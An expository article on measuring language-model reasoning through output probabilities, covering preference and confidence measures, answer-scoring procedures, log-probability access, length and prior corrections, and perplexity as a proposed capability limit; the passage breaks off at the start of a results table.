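# Evaluating language-model reasoning through output distributions: preference and confidence as measures

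## What an output distribution is and what it can measure

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Given a question, it gives some probability to every possible answer, including wrong ones. Most tests of reasoning discard these probabilities and only mark the model's one output answer right or wrong. Other research uses the probabilities to measure which answer the model favours (its preference) and how strongly it favours it (its confidence).

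Two models can choose the same wrong answer even though one assigns it only slightly more probability than the alternative and the other assigns the alternative almost none. Their output distributions show this difference, which is lost if both answers are simply marked wrong. But many things besides reasoning can affect a probability, such as how common a phrase is in ordinary writing or where an option appears in a list.

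### From a prompt to the probability of an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens match a word fairly closely; in other languages they tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, passes these through the layers of a neural network, and arrives at one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every token gets a positive share and the shares add up to one:

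P(w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the score of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

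The same procedure fixes the probability of any longer stretch. To produce "all the", the model must first draw "all" and then, given "all", draw "the", so the probability of the pair is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is the chain rule of probability. For a question q and an answer a of n tokens it reads:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The term "output distribution" covers both the probabilities of the next token and the probabilities of whole answers, which are calculated from next-token probabilities using the chain rule.

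In practice, evaluators work with logarithms. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer. For "all the", the natural logs are −0.82 and −0.26, which sum to −1.08, and *e* to the power −1.08 is 0.34 again. One reason for using logs is that the probability of a long answer can be too small for a computer to store. If an answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, but its log-probability is −921. Logs also turn ratios into differences. If one answer is twice as probable as another, their log-probabilities differ by 0.69, however likely or unlikely the two answers are.

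The full distribution over answers is too large to write out. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different texts of length L, and *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) gives this count as the first obstacle to comparing such distributions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of twenty tokens. Evaluators therefore either compute the probability of each answer on a short, fixed list, or let the model answer many times and count how often each answer occurs. Counting also works for commercial models whose owners do not release the probabilities.

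Sampling adds another setting, the temperature T, which divides every score before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5 a ratio of two to one becomes four to one. The ranking of the tokens does not change.

### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning models

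What the probabilities represent depends on how developers trained the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and often doesn't do what a request asks. Jurafsky and Martin quote an early system that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

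A post-trained model has had further training, in which developers may show it instructions with suitable responses, show it pairs of responses with the better one chosen by a person or another model, or reward it for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is a post-trained model trained to write a long one. The working becomes part of the context for everything after it, so the probability of the final answer depends on that working and may differ a good deal from the probability of the same answer straight after the question.

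Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, show why the kind of training matters to anyone reading the numbers. Their example is a biased coin; say that it lands heads 60 times in 100. A base model that had read only faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, because pretraining rewards a match with the frequencies in the text. A model trained to guess the next toss correctly should give "heads" a probability of 1, because always naming the likelier side wins most often. Neither model is malfunctioning, but only the first number is an estimate of how the coin behaves. (Actual post-training usually stops short of the extreme, since developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution.)

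Wagner and Abend conclude that evaluators should not use token probabilities to estimate the chance that an answer is right, and should instead have the model state that chance in words or numbers. They grant that stated probabilities are often very inaccurate too, but think better training could fix this. Their argument does not apply to using token probabilities to find out which answer a model tends to give. It does imply that "the model gives this answer a probability of 0.9" and "this answer has a 90% chance of being right" are separate claims, and that the second needs its own evidence.

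### Preference, confidence and what they are evidence of

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of research on how language models reason, defines reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. It distinguishes reasoning performance from reasoning behaviour. Performance concerns the outcome of the process and is usually measured by accuracy. Behaviour is the system's response to the task, in particular the actions, expressions and underlying mechanisms it exhibits during the process. For example, a student who copies the right answer performs as well as one who derives it, but their behaviour differs.

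The survey sorts methods for studying behaviour by what the evaluator examines: the model's conclusions, its written rationale, its replies in a test that adapts to them, or the network's internal workings. It places output distributions under conclusions. This is slightly awkward because the evaluator hopes to learn about the reasoning process but sees only its end product, though in more detail than a single answer would give.

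Mondorf and Plank distinguish two ways to read output distributions. To measure *preference*, the evaluator compares the likelihoods of a predefined set of candidate answers, looking for a tendency towards particular ones. Their example is *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models show biases familiar from human decision-making. To measure *confidence*, the evaluator treats the probability that the model assigns to an answer as the model's confidence in it, as in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022).

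The words "preference" and "confidence" normally describe people, and both imply more than these measurements show. Here, a preference means only that a model's probabilities or choices favor one option, not that the model wants it. "Confidence" is used even more loosely, because researchers also apply it to measures other than token probabilities. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) measured it by whether a model kept its answer when prompted to reconsider, and by the model's self-reported confidence score. They found that token probabilities only partly explained the results. A confidence figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

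Mondorf and Plank credit conclusion-based methods with being controlled, comparable between models, and easy to automate and reproduce. But they rate them as less reliable than methods that consider how the model reached its answer, because first-token probabilities in multiple-choice tests are often not robust, a model's final answer does not always agree with its written reasoning, and the test questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Reading probabilities instead of marking answers does not reduce this last problem, since a memorised answer can have a probability close to 1 without any reasoning behind it.

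### One syllogism, three measurements

The argument "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises could be true even if no diamonds were transparent. The same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as in "All cats are animals. Some animals are dogs. So some cats are dogs." Itzhak and colleagues used a syllogism nearly identical to the diamond one to test for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

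Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether an argument is valid or invalid. For simplicity, assume each label is a single token. In this invented example, the model gives "valid" a probability of 0.60 and "invalid" 0.30. The remaining 0.10 is on other tokens, such as a "The" that would open a full sentence.

Accuracy records one error. It would record the same error if the probabilities were 0.46 and 0.44, or 0.99 and 0.01.

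The preference measure shows a lean towards "valid". The evaluator is comparing answers within a fixed set, so they drop the 0.10 that falls outside it and rescale the two remaining probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. This calculation doesn't use the right answer, so preference can also be measured where no right answer exists. Itzhak and colleagues did this with choices between phones that differed in price and quality.

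Confidence measures how strongly the model favours its preferred answer, here by two to one. Lampinen and colleagues express it as the gap in log-probability between the top two answers, after correcting for how probable each answer is to begin with. Without that correction, the gap here is −0.51 − (−1.20), or 0.69. Other evaluators might report the raw probability of "valid", 0.60, or the rescaled probability, 0.67. All these measures describe the same output and depend on the temperature. At T = 0.5, the same model would favour "valid" by four to one.

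If the two probabilities were swapped, the preference would reverse and the answer would become correct, but the confidence would stay the same. Confidence on a single question therefore cannot show whether the model is right. An evaluator needs many questions to test whether high confidence and correct answers go together.

The best systems no longer typically make this mistake. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. The difference was 46.9 percentage points for the small Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

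### From a probability to the quality of reasoning

We need two inferences to get from the model's probability of 0.60 on "valid" to the conclusion that it reasons badly about syllogisms or lets belief override logic. The first is that the model has a stable disposition to favour "valid" on this argument, however the question is worded. The second is that this disposition comes from how the model handles the premises, and so reflects the quality of its reasoning.

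The first inference fails if the lean disappears when the evaluator names "invalid" before "valid", attaches letters to the options, or asks whether the conclusion follows instead of whether the argument is valid. The 0.60 would then describe the model's response to only one prompt. The second inference can fail even if the lean survives all of these changes. The model may be responding to whether the conclusion is true, based on stored facts about diamonds. It may tend to label any argument valid, or it may be getting the logical form wrong. The probability and the accuracy score are the same in all three cases.

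Linguists have a similar dispute about grammar. A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because it says something unusual, so low probability alone does not show that it is ungrammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as the product of two hidden causes, its message and its grammaticality. It argues for isolating grammaticality by comparing sentences with nearly the same message, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here." The syllogism can be tested in a similar way by keeping its form and replacing the diamonds and gems with made-up words, as Itzhak and colleagues did. If the probability of "valid" then drops from 0.60 to 0.30, the believable content accounted for much of the original probability. If it stays near 0.60, a general tendency to answer "valid" or a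 logical error becomes the more likely explanation, and telling those apart would require valid arguments in the same made-up words.

Matched comparisons rule out some explanations for a difference in probability, but not all of them. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that researchers have used sentence probabilities as evidence of both grammatical knowledge and knowledge about events, and asks which kind of knowledge the probabilities represent. For the syllogism, a good comparison can show that believability raises the probability of "valid" without showing what the model did with the premises.

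## Choosing which answer probabilities to read

The syllogism example, with its probability of 0.60 on "valid", assumed that each possible answer was a single token and that the model gave it immediately after the question. Most real answers are several tokens long and can be worded in many ways, and post-trained models often begin their reply with something other than the answer. So an evaluator has to decide which probabilities represent each answer. Three procedures are common, and they can give very different results for the same model on the same questions.

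### Three procedures

Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, discusses the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" Suppose the options are a chicken, a puppy and a lizard. (The probabilities that follow are invented.)

In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The evaluator appends each option, such as "a puppy", to the prompt in turn, runs the model on the combined text and reads the probability the model gave to each token of the option. The option's score is the product of these probabilities or the sum of their logs. The evaluator takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer, without having the model generate any text. If "a chicken" scores 0.0006, "a puppy" 0.0004 and "a lizard" 0.0001, the model's answer is "a chicken". The scores are small because most of the probability went to answers that are not among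 the options, such as "an elephant".

Scoring each option by the probability of its text takes one run per option and requires an interface that gives probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. It works well for models that cannot follow instructions, and for tasks that amount to continuing a passage or filling a gap. Longer options tend to score lower and stock phrases higher, so evaluators usually correct the scores before comparing them.

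In answer-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as "A. a chicken", "B. a puppy" and "C. a lizard" and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once and compares the probabilities of A, B and C as the next token. If these are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.05, the model's answer is the puppy. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens, and rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06.

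Reading the probabilities of the option letters takes the least compute of these procedures, because one run is enough for any number of options. Each letter is one token, so the probabilities need no correction for length. But the model must be able to connect each letter with its option, which small base models often fail to do. The model can also give some letters more probability regardless of which options they label.

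The third procedure is to let the model write its reply and extract the answer from the text. It works with any model that can stay on the question, needs no access to probabilities, and is the only one of the three that lets the model reason before it answers. A program can extract the answer by searching for a pattern such as "the answer is (B)", or a second model or a person can read the reply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, point out that patterns need adjusting to each model's style of response, and that using a strong commercial model to read replies is expensive and hard for others to reproduce. They instead trained a small open model on 2,000 replies they had labelled by hand, and it identified the chosen option correctly in about 99% of test cases. Its categories had to include "no correct answer", "refusal" and "I do not know", because models sometimes give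 replies that match no option.

One reply shows a choice but no distribution. To estimate the distribution, the evaluator samples many replies at a fixed temperature and counts the answers. If an answer has true probability p, its share among n independent replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an answer has a probability of 0.7, the standard error with 100 replies is 0.046, so the count will usually fall between 61 and 79. With ten replies the standard error is 0.145, too large to distinguish a model that strongly favours an answer from one that barely does. Rare answers are even harder to measure by counting, since one with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 replies, whereas a log-probability would give its probability exactly.

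Sampling has a compensating strength when the model reasons first. The probability of answer a to question q is then a sum over every chain of thought r that the model might write:

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

This sum has far too many terms to compute, one for each possible chain. The probability of "B" at the end of one chain is only P(a | q, r) for that chain, which may be close to 1 even if half of all chains end in "A". Sampling whole replies estimates the sum, but twenty replies of 2,000 tokens each require 40,000 generation steps, while answer-letter scoring requires one.

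The three results measure different quantities, not the same quantity with different degrees of accuracy. Answer-text scoring measures the probability of a particular wording after the question. Answer-letter scoring measures the probability of a label after the question and all the options. The share of sampled replies measures how often the model reaches an option when it writes freely, however it gets there. The chicken can therefore score higher than the puppy on the first measure and lower on the other two without any contradiction in the model's probabilities.

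### Which providers return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can use all three procedures, but the provider of a commercial model decides which ones are available. OpenAI's reference documentation lists log-probabilities among the extra data developers can request with a model's messages. These cover tokens that the model wrote. Developers cannot submit an answer and get its probability, which rules out answer-text scoring. Answer-letter scoring is still possible if all the letters are among the limited number of most probable tokens that the interface returns for the answer position.

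Whether a request returns log-probabilities also depends on the model and the settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who wanted log-probabilities as a signal of confidence had to turn reasoning off because the interface does not support them for reasoning output. Even then, the list came back empty whenever the request also required the answer in a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request for the 20 most probable tokens succeeded with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini.

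Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Not all newer models have kept them. One user's post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, and reports that it had worked until that day. Another, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities while the older 2.5 Flash still did. These are individual users' reports, and Google may have changed the behaviour since. Anthropic's documentation for Claude described no log-probability option through 2025.

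For many of the strongest commercial models, then, repeated sampling is the only way to estimate a distribution over answers. Most published results on log-probabilities therefore concern open models or older commercial ones.

### How far the procedures disagree

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared the procedures on questions about non-literal language. Each item contained a situation in which someone makes an ironic, indirect, metaphorical or similar remark, and a question about what the speaker meant. The seven types of item had 20 to 40 items each, with human answers for comparison. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, text-davinci-002, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the smaller FLAN-T5-XL.

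Answer-letter scoring gave the most accurate results for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free writing did slightly better, with the highest accuracy of any combination in the study, and even answer-text scoring beat answer-letter scoring. For text-davinci-002, the best method depended on the type of item. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried two less common methods, but neither was worth the effort. In one, the model rated each option on a five-point scale. In the other, they compared the network's internal representation of each option with that of the question.

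The choice mattered more for the weaker models, for which evaluators most need an accurate number. Tsvilodub and colleagues also point out that when several acceptable procedures give different answers, a researcher can pick one after seeing the results, perhaps without intending to mislead. They suggest that researchers register the procedure in advance. No one can now repeat the half of their study that used GPT models, because OpenAI shut off access to both models after they had finished.

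#### First tokens and written answers

Answer-letter scoring assumes that the model is about to answer with a letter, but a model trained for conversation may start with a word such as "Sure" or "The". Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 as the first token, A has 0.02 and B has 0.01. The evaluator records A because it is more probable than B, even though the model is unlikely to start with either letter and might go on to write "Sure! The puppy is the heaviest, so the answer is B."

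Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared post-trained models' first-token probabilities with their written answers. For some models, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written answer in over 60% of cases. The two measures also gave different refusal rates and different distributions of answers over the options. The mismatch was worst in models trained heavily on conversation or safety. It persisted even when the prompt required the reply to begin with an option letter or gave an example to copy.

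In the follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues asked which of the two answers is more robust. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and told the models to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Questions where first token and written answer differ | MMLU score by first token | MMLU score by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
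| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma ranks last when scored by first token, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but second when scored by written answer. Its first-token score is low mainly because it tended to begin its replies with "Answer:". That score alone would therefore greatly understate Gemma's knowledge of the 57 subjects.

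An evaluator can instead read the answer letter's probability at a later token. Wang and colleagues used the third token for Gemma and the second for the Llama models, whose answers begin with a space, and this helped slightly. The written answers still changed less when the researchers misspelled words, swapped their order or shuffled the options, and this advantage grew with the rate of mismatch. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers showed less bias towards particular letters than first-token probabilities did, even after a statistical correction for that bias. The methods performed similarly for Mistral, which usually began with a letter as instructed.

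The written answers were more often correct as well as steadier. Steadiness alone would not prove that the written answer is the better measure, since a model that always wrote "C" would be perfectly steady. The higher accuracy is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious way that misreading a model's choices would make it look better informed. The written answer is also what a user receives, so for a model built to converse it is the behaviour under study, and the first-token probability is at best a prediction of it.

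All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest in the table has 13 billion parameters. Current models follow format instructions far better, so their mismatch rates may well be closer to Mistral's than to Gemma's. Reasoning models begin their output with a chain of thought, so the first token is never the answer. The evaluator must either turn the reasoning off, which changes the system under test, or read the answer probabilities after the chain ends.

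#### Showing the options

The procedures also differ in whether the model has the other options to compare. ARC is a set of school science questions in two parts, Easy and Challenge. For years, developers commonly tested their models on it by answer-text scoring, without showing the model the options. Borchmann observed that some of the questions make little sense without them. One can judge whether a jar of pickles contains only a solution without seeing the other options, but whether a puppy has the greatest mass depends on whether the alternative is a lizard or a horse. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Borchmann estimated that 21% of the Easy questions and 31% of the Challenge questions require this kind of comparison.

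When Borchmann listed the options and scored letters instead, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 64% to 93% on ARC Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test. The gap between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge shrank by up to a factor of six. Much of the Challenge questions' apparent difficulty had therefore come from the evaluation procedure.

Developers seldom state which procedure they used. Borchmann ran both on each model and checked which result matched the published score. Several developers had apparently switched procedures between model generations without announcing it.

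| Model | Published ARC Challenge score | Measured, options hidden | Measured, options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 47.3% | 86.6% |

In the published figures, Llama improved by 35.5 percentage points between its second and third generations. When both generations are tested the same way, the gain is 6.8 points with the answer options hidden and 11.7 with them shown. Most of the published gain therefore came from the change of procedure. The procedure also affects rankings, since Qwen 14B trails Llama 2 70B by ten points when the options are hidden and leads by seven when they are shown.

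Borchmann recommends showing the options for nearly all multiple-choice tests, partly because people taking the same tests see them. That seems right for comparing models with people, but the 93% does not measure scientific knowledge alone. The comparison changes two things at once, since the model sees the options and also answers with a letter, and comparative questions account for only part of the improvement. Seeing the options also helps a model that does not know the answer, because it can rule out implausible ones or pick up patterns in how the wrong answers are written. Borchmann acknowledges the risk from such patterns and the possible effect of the order of the options, but judges that the benefits outweigh them.

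### Do probabilities reveal ability that answers hide?

On reasoning tasks, written answers have so far mostly performed better than answer probabilities, but researchers who study grammar and world knowledge in language models have often found the reverse.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. The direct method compares the probabilities the model assigns to two matched sentences, such as the pair about the keys to the cabinet. Prompting shows the model both sentences and asks which is better English, so the model has to understand a question about language and report a judgement, as well as know the rule. The direct comparisons generally gave better results, and the prompted answers agreed with them less as the wording of the prompt moved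 further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the rule.

*Elements of World Knowledge* (EWoK; Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison beyond grammar. Each of its 4,374 items pairs two situations with two statements. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano is on Ali's right, and if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left. A model passes if it gives each statement a higher probability after the matching situation than after the other one. Since the comparison is between two probabilities of the same statement, the statement's length and familiarity cancel out. The researchers tested 20 open models this way and also by asking them to rate or choose. All the models did worse than people, but most did better on the probability comparison than when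 prompted.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, offer an explanation from developmental psychology. A young child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the instructions are confusing. In their experiments on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar, models scored lower when the task format was more demanding. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If the gap keeps shrinking as models improve, task format will hide less of their ability, and the case for direct measurement will weaken.

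Later work gives some support to that reading. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction and found high accuracy by both methods. But they found no evidence that a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities in particular, because the answers predicted those probabilities no better than they predicted a very similar model's. The two methods can therefore both be accurate while measuring different things.

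Even a well-matched pair leaves some doubt about which kind of knowledge the probabilities reflect. A more basic limit for reasoning is that direct measurement helps only when the model could have the answer ready at the next token, as with verb agreement or which way Ali is facing. Many problems take more steps. Asked for 347 × 68, a model might give the correct answer, 23,596, a probability of 0.05 if it has to answer at once and 0.99 after writing out the partial products. The low figure accurately reflects what the model can do in one step, but it is a badly misleading measure of whether the model can multiply. So although direct probabilities can reveal knowledge that a clumsy prompt hides, they can also miss an ability that the model exercises only by writing.

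Both findings are reasons not to infer inability from a single procedure. If a small model fails a prompted test, its probabilities are worth checking. If a model's probabilities favour the wrong answer to a multi-step problem, it is worth letting the model work through the steps.

### Likelihood as a measure during training

Developers still rely heavily on likelihoods when they build a model. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, which makes its written answers hard to mark. Scoring fixed options by their likelihood avoids this problem. Borchmann notes that this method gives a usable result even for a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining) and doesn't require parsing any text.

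Likelihoods also change before accuracy does. Suppose that between two checkpoints the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while a wrong option stays at 0.02. Accuracy is zero at both checkpoints, but the log-probability of the right answer has risen by 2.3, so a developer deciding between two mixtures of training data can see that one of them is working.

It is tempting to go a step further and forecast accuracy from the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed why this works badly for multiple-choice tests. They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed the calculation that leads from likelihood to accuracy. It begins with the log-probability of the right answer and converts that to a probability. Next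 it rescales the probability so that the listed options add up to one:

P_options(right) = P(right) / Σ_o P(o)

The sum runs over the listed options o. The last step scores the question 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. Each step made the result less closely related to the amount of computation used to train the model.

The cause is the denominator, which includes the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and the right one starts at 0.01 and the wrong one at 0.02, so the right option's share is one third. With more training, the right option rises to 0.04. If the wrong option has reached 0.03, the right option's share is 57% and the model gets the question right. If the wrong option has reached 0.08, the share is still one third and the model gets the question wrong, although the right answer has become four times as probable in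 both cases. The second pattern can easily arise, because a model that learns that a question calls for an animal's name will raise the probability of every animal on the list. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, question by question, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest may be feasible.

Something similar happens when evaluators compare whole models by perplexity, the standard summary of how well a model predicts a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token of the text, take the probability that the model gave it, take the negative natural log, and average the results. This is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and *e* to that power is the perplexity:

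log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ_i log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

Lower perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens at each step.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For perplexity to favor a new model that is more confident than the old one, the new model's accuracy has to rise enough to offset the heavier penalty on confident errors. For example, on a test of two-option questions, a model that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time has a perplexity of 1.65 on the correct answers. A second model that always gives its chosen answer 0.99 and is right 85% of the time has a perplexity of 2.01, which is worse even though the model is more accurate.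 The second model would have to be right on more than 89% of the questions to match the first model's perplexity.

These limitations now matter for policy. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure of capability and as one basis for common limits on how far they push their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which Raschka says the company measured on code held out of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit, arguing that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, that developers can shift the figure through choices in training and evaluation,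 and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier path. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how the measure could be gamed with the extreme case of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on any text containing one. They still support the proposal as one measure among several. Kaplan's point that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning bears most directly on reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. On a general index of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149.

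## Correcting for answer length and common phrases

The probability of an answer's exact wording depends on its length and phrasing as well as on how well the answer fits the question. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. If an idea has several common wordings, its probability is split among them, but usually only one of them is on the list of answers. Stock phrases such as "I don't know" can be fairly probable after almost any question.

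The usual corrections take only a line or two of arithmetic, but they can change which option ranks first. No single correction works best on every test.

### Answer length

The uncorrected score of an answer a with n tokens is its total log-probability:

total(a) = Σ_i log P(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

Two common corrections divide this total by the answer's length:

per-token(a) = total(a) / n

per-byte(a) = total(a) / (number of bytes in a)

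In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. The scores can disagree even on a simple pair of options, as in this invented example:

| | Token probabilities | Product | Total log-probability | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (16 bytes) | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.100 | −2.30 | −1.15 | −0.144 |
| Option 2 (14 bytes) | 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.090 | −2.41 | −0.60 | −0.172 |

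Option 1 has the higher total score. Option 2 scores higher per token because its later tokens are easy to predict, which raises its average. Option 1 scores higher per byte because it has two long words, while option 2 has four short ones.

Another drawback of the per-token score is that it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. As *multiple choice normalization*, from the research group EleutherAI, explains, two models could give every sentence the same probability and still get different per-token scores. For this reason, EleutherAI's widely used evaluation program reports raw and per-byte results but not per-token ones.

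Dividing by length does not make the score independent of length. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best of four endings for a short passage. Total log-probability fell as the endings got longer, as expected, but the per-token score rose. Their explanation is that tokens get easier to predict as the context grows, so longer endings have a larger share of easy tokens. The per-byte score was also correlated with length.

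This matters on HellaSwag because the endings often differ in length. In half of the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. When endings were scored per token, the small model Llama 3.2 1B was right on 72% of the questions whose correct ending was the longest and on 59% of the rest. A bias towards long endings would produce this gap, although the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

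*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) reports that on other benchmarks, too, dividing by length frequently over-corrects and so favours long answers. Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, computes the probability of each option given an explicit assumption about how probable each answer length is. It needs no extra model runs, and its results depended less on length than those of either the raw or the length-divided score.

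### Competing wordings and the prior-corrected score

A good answer can also have a low probability because different wordings (surface forms) of the same idea compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this surface form competition in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and give the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A."

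Their remedy compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt:

corrected(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | neutral prompt)

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The score is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). "Domain-conditional" means that the neutral prompt still indicates what kind of text should follow. The prompt might be just "because" for a question about causes, or "? the answer is:" for a general question. Holtzman and colleagues first tried estimating an answer's probability without this prompt, but the estimates varied wildly because models do not learn to produce isolated fragments of documents.

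In the syllogism about diamonds, "valid" had a probability of 0.60 and "invalid" 0.30. Suppose that after the neutral prompt "Answer:" the same model gives "valid" 0.04 and "invalid" 0.01. The question has made "valid" 15 times as probable and "invalid" 30 times as probable, so the corrected scores are log 15, or 2.71, and log 30, or 3.40. The model's choice is now "invalid", which is correct. The gap between the scores is still 0.69, but in the other direction, because "valid" was four times as probable as "invalid" without the argument and only twice as probable with it. Lampinen and colleagues' measure of confidence is based on this kind of correction.

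Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, using 16 test sets and no worked examples in the prompts. Depending on the model, the corrected score was the best or joint best on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets. These are some of the accuracies for the largest model:

| Test | Total | Per token | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
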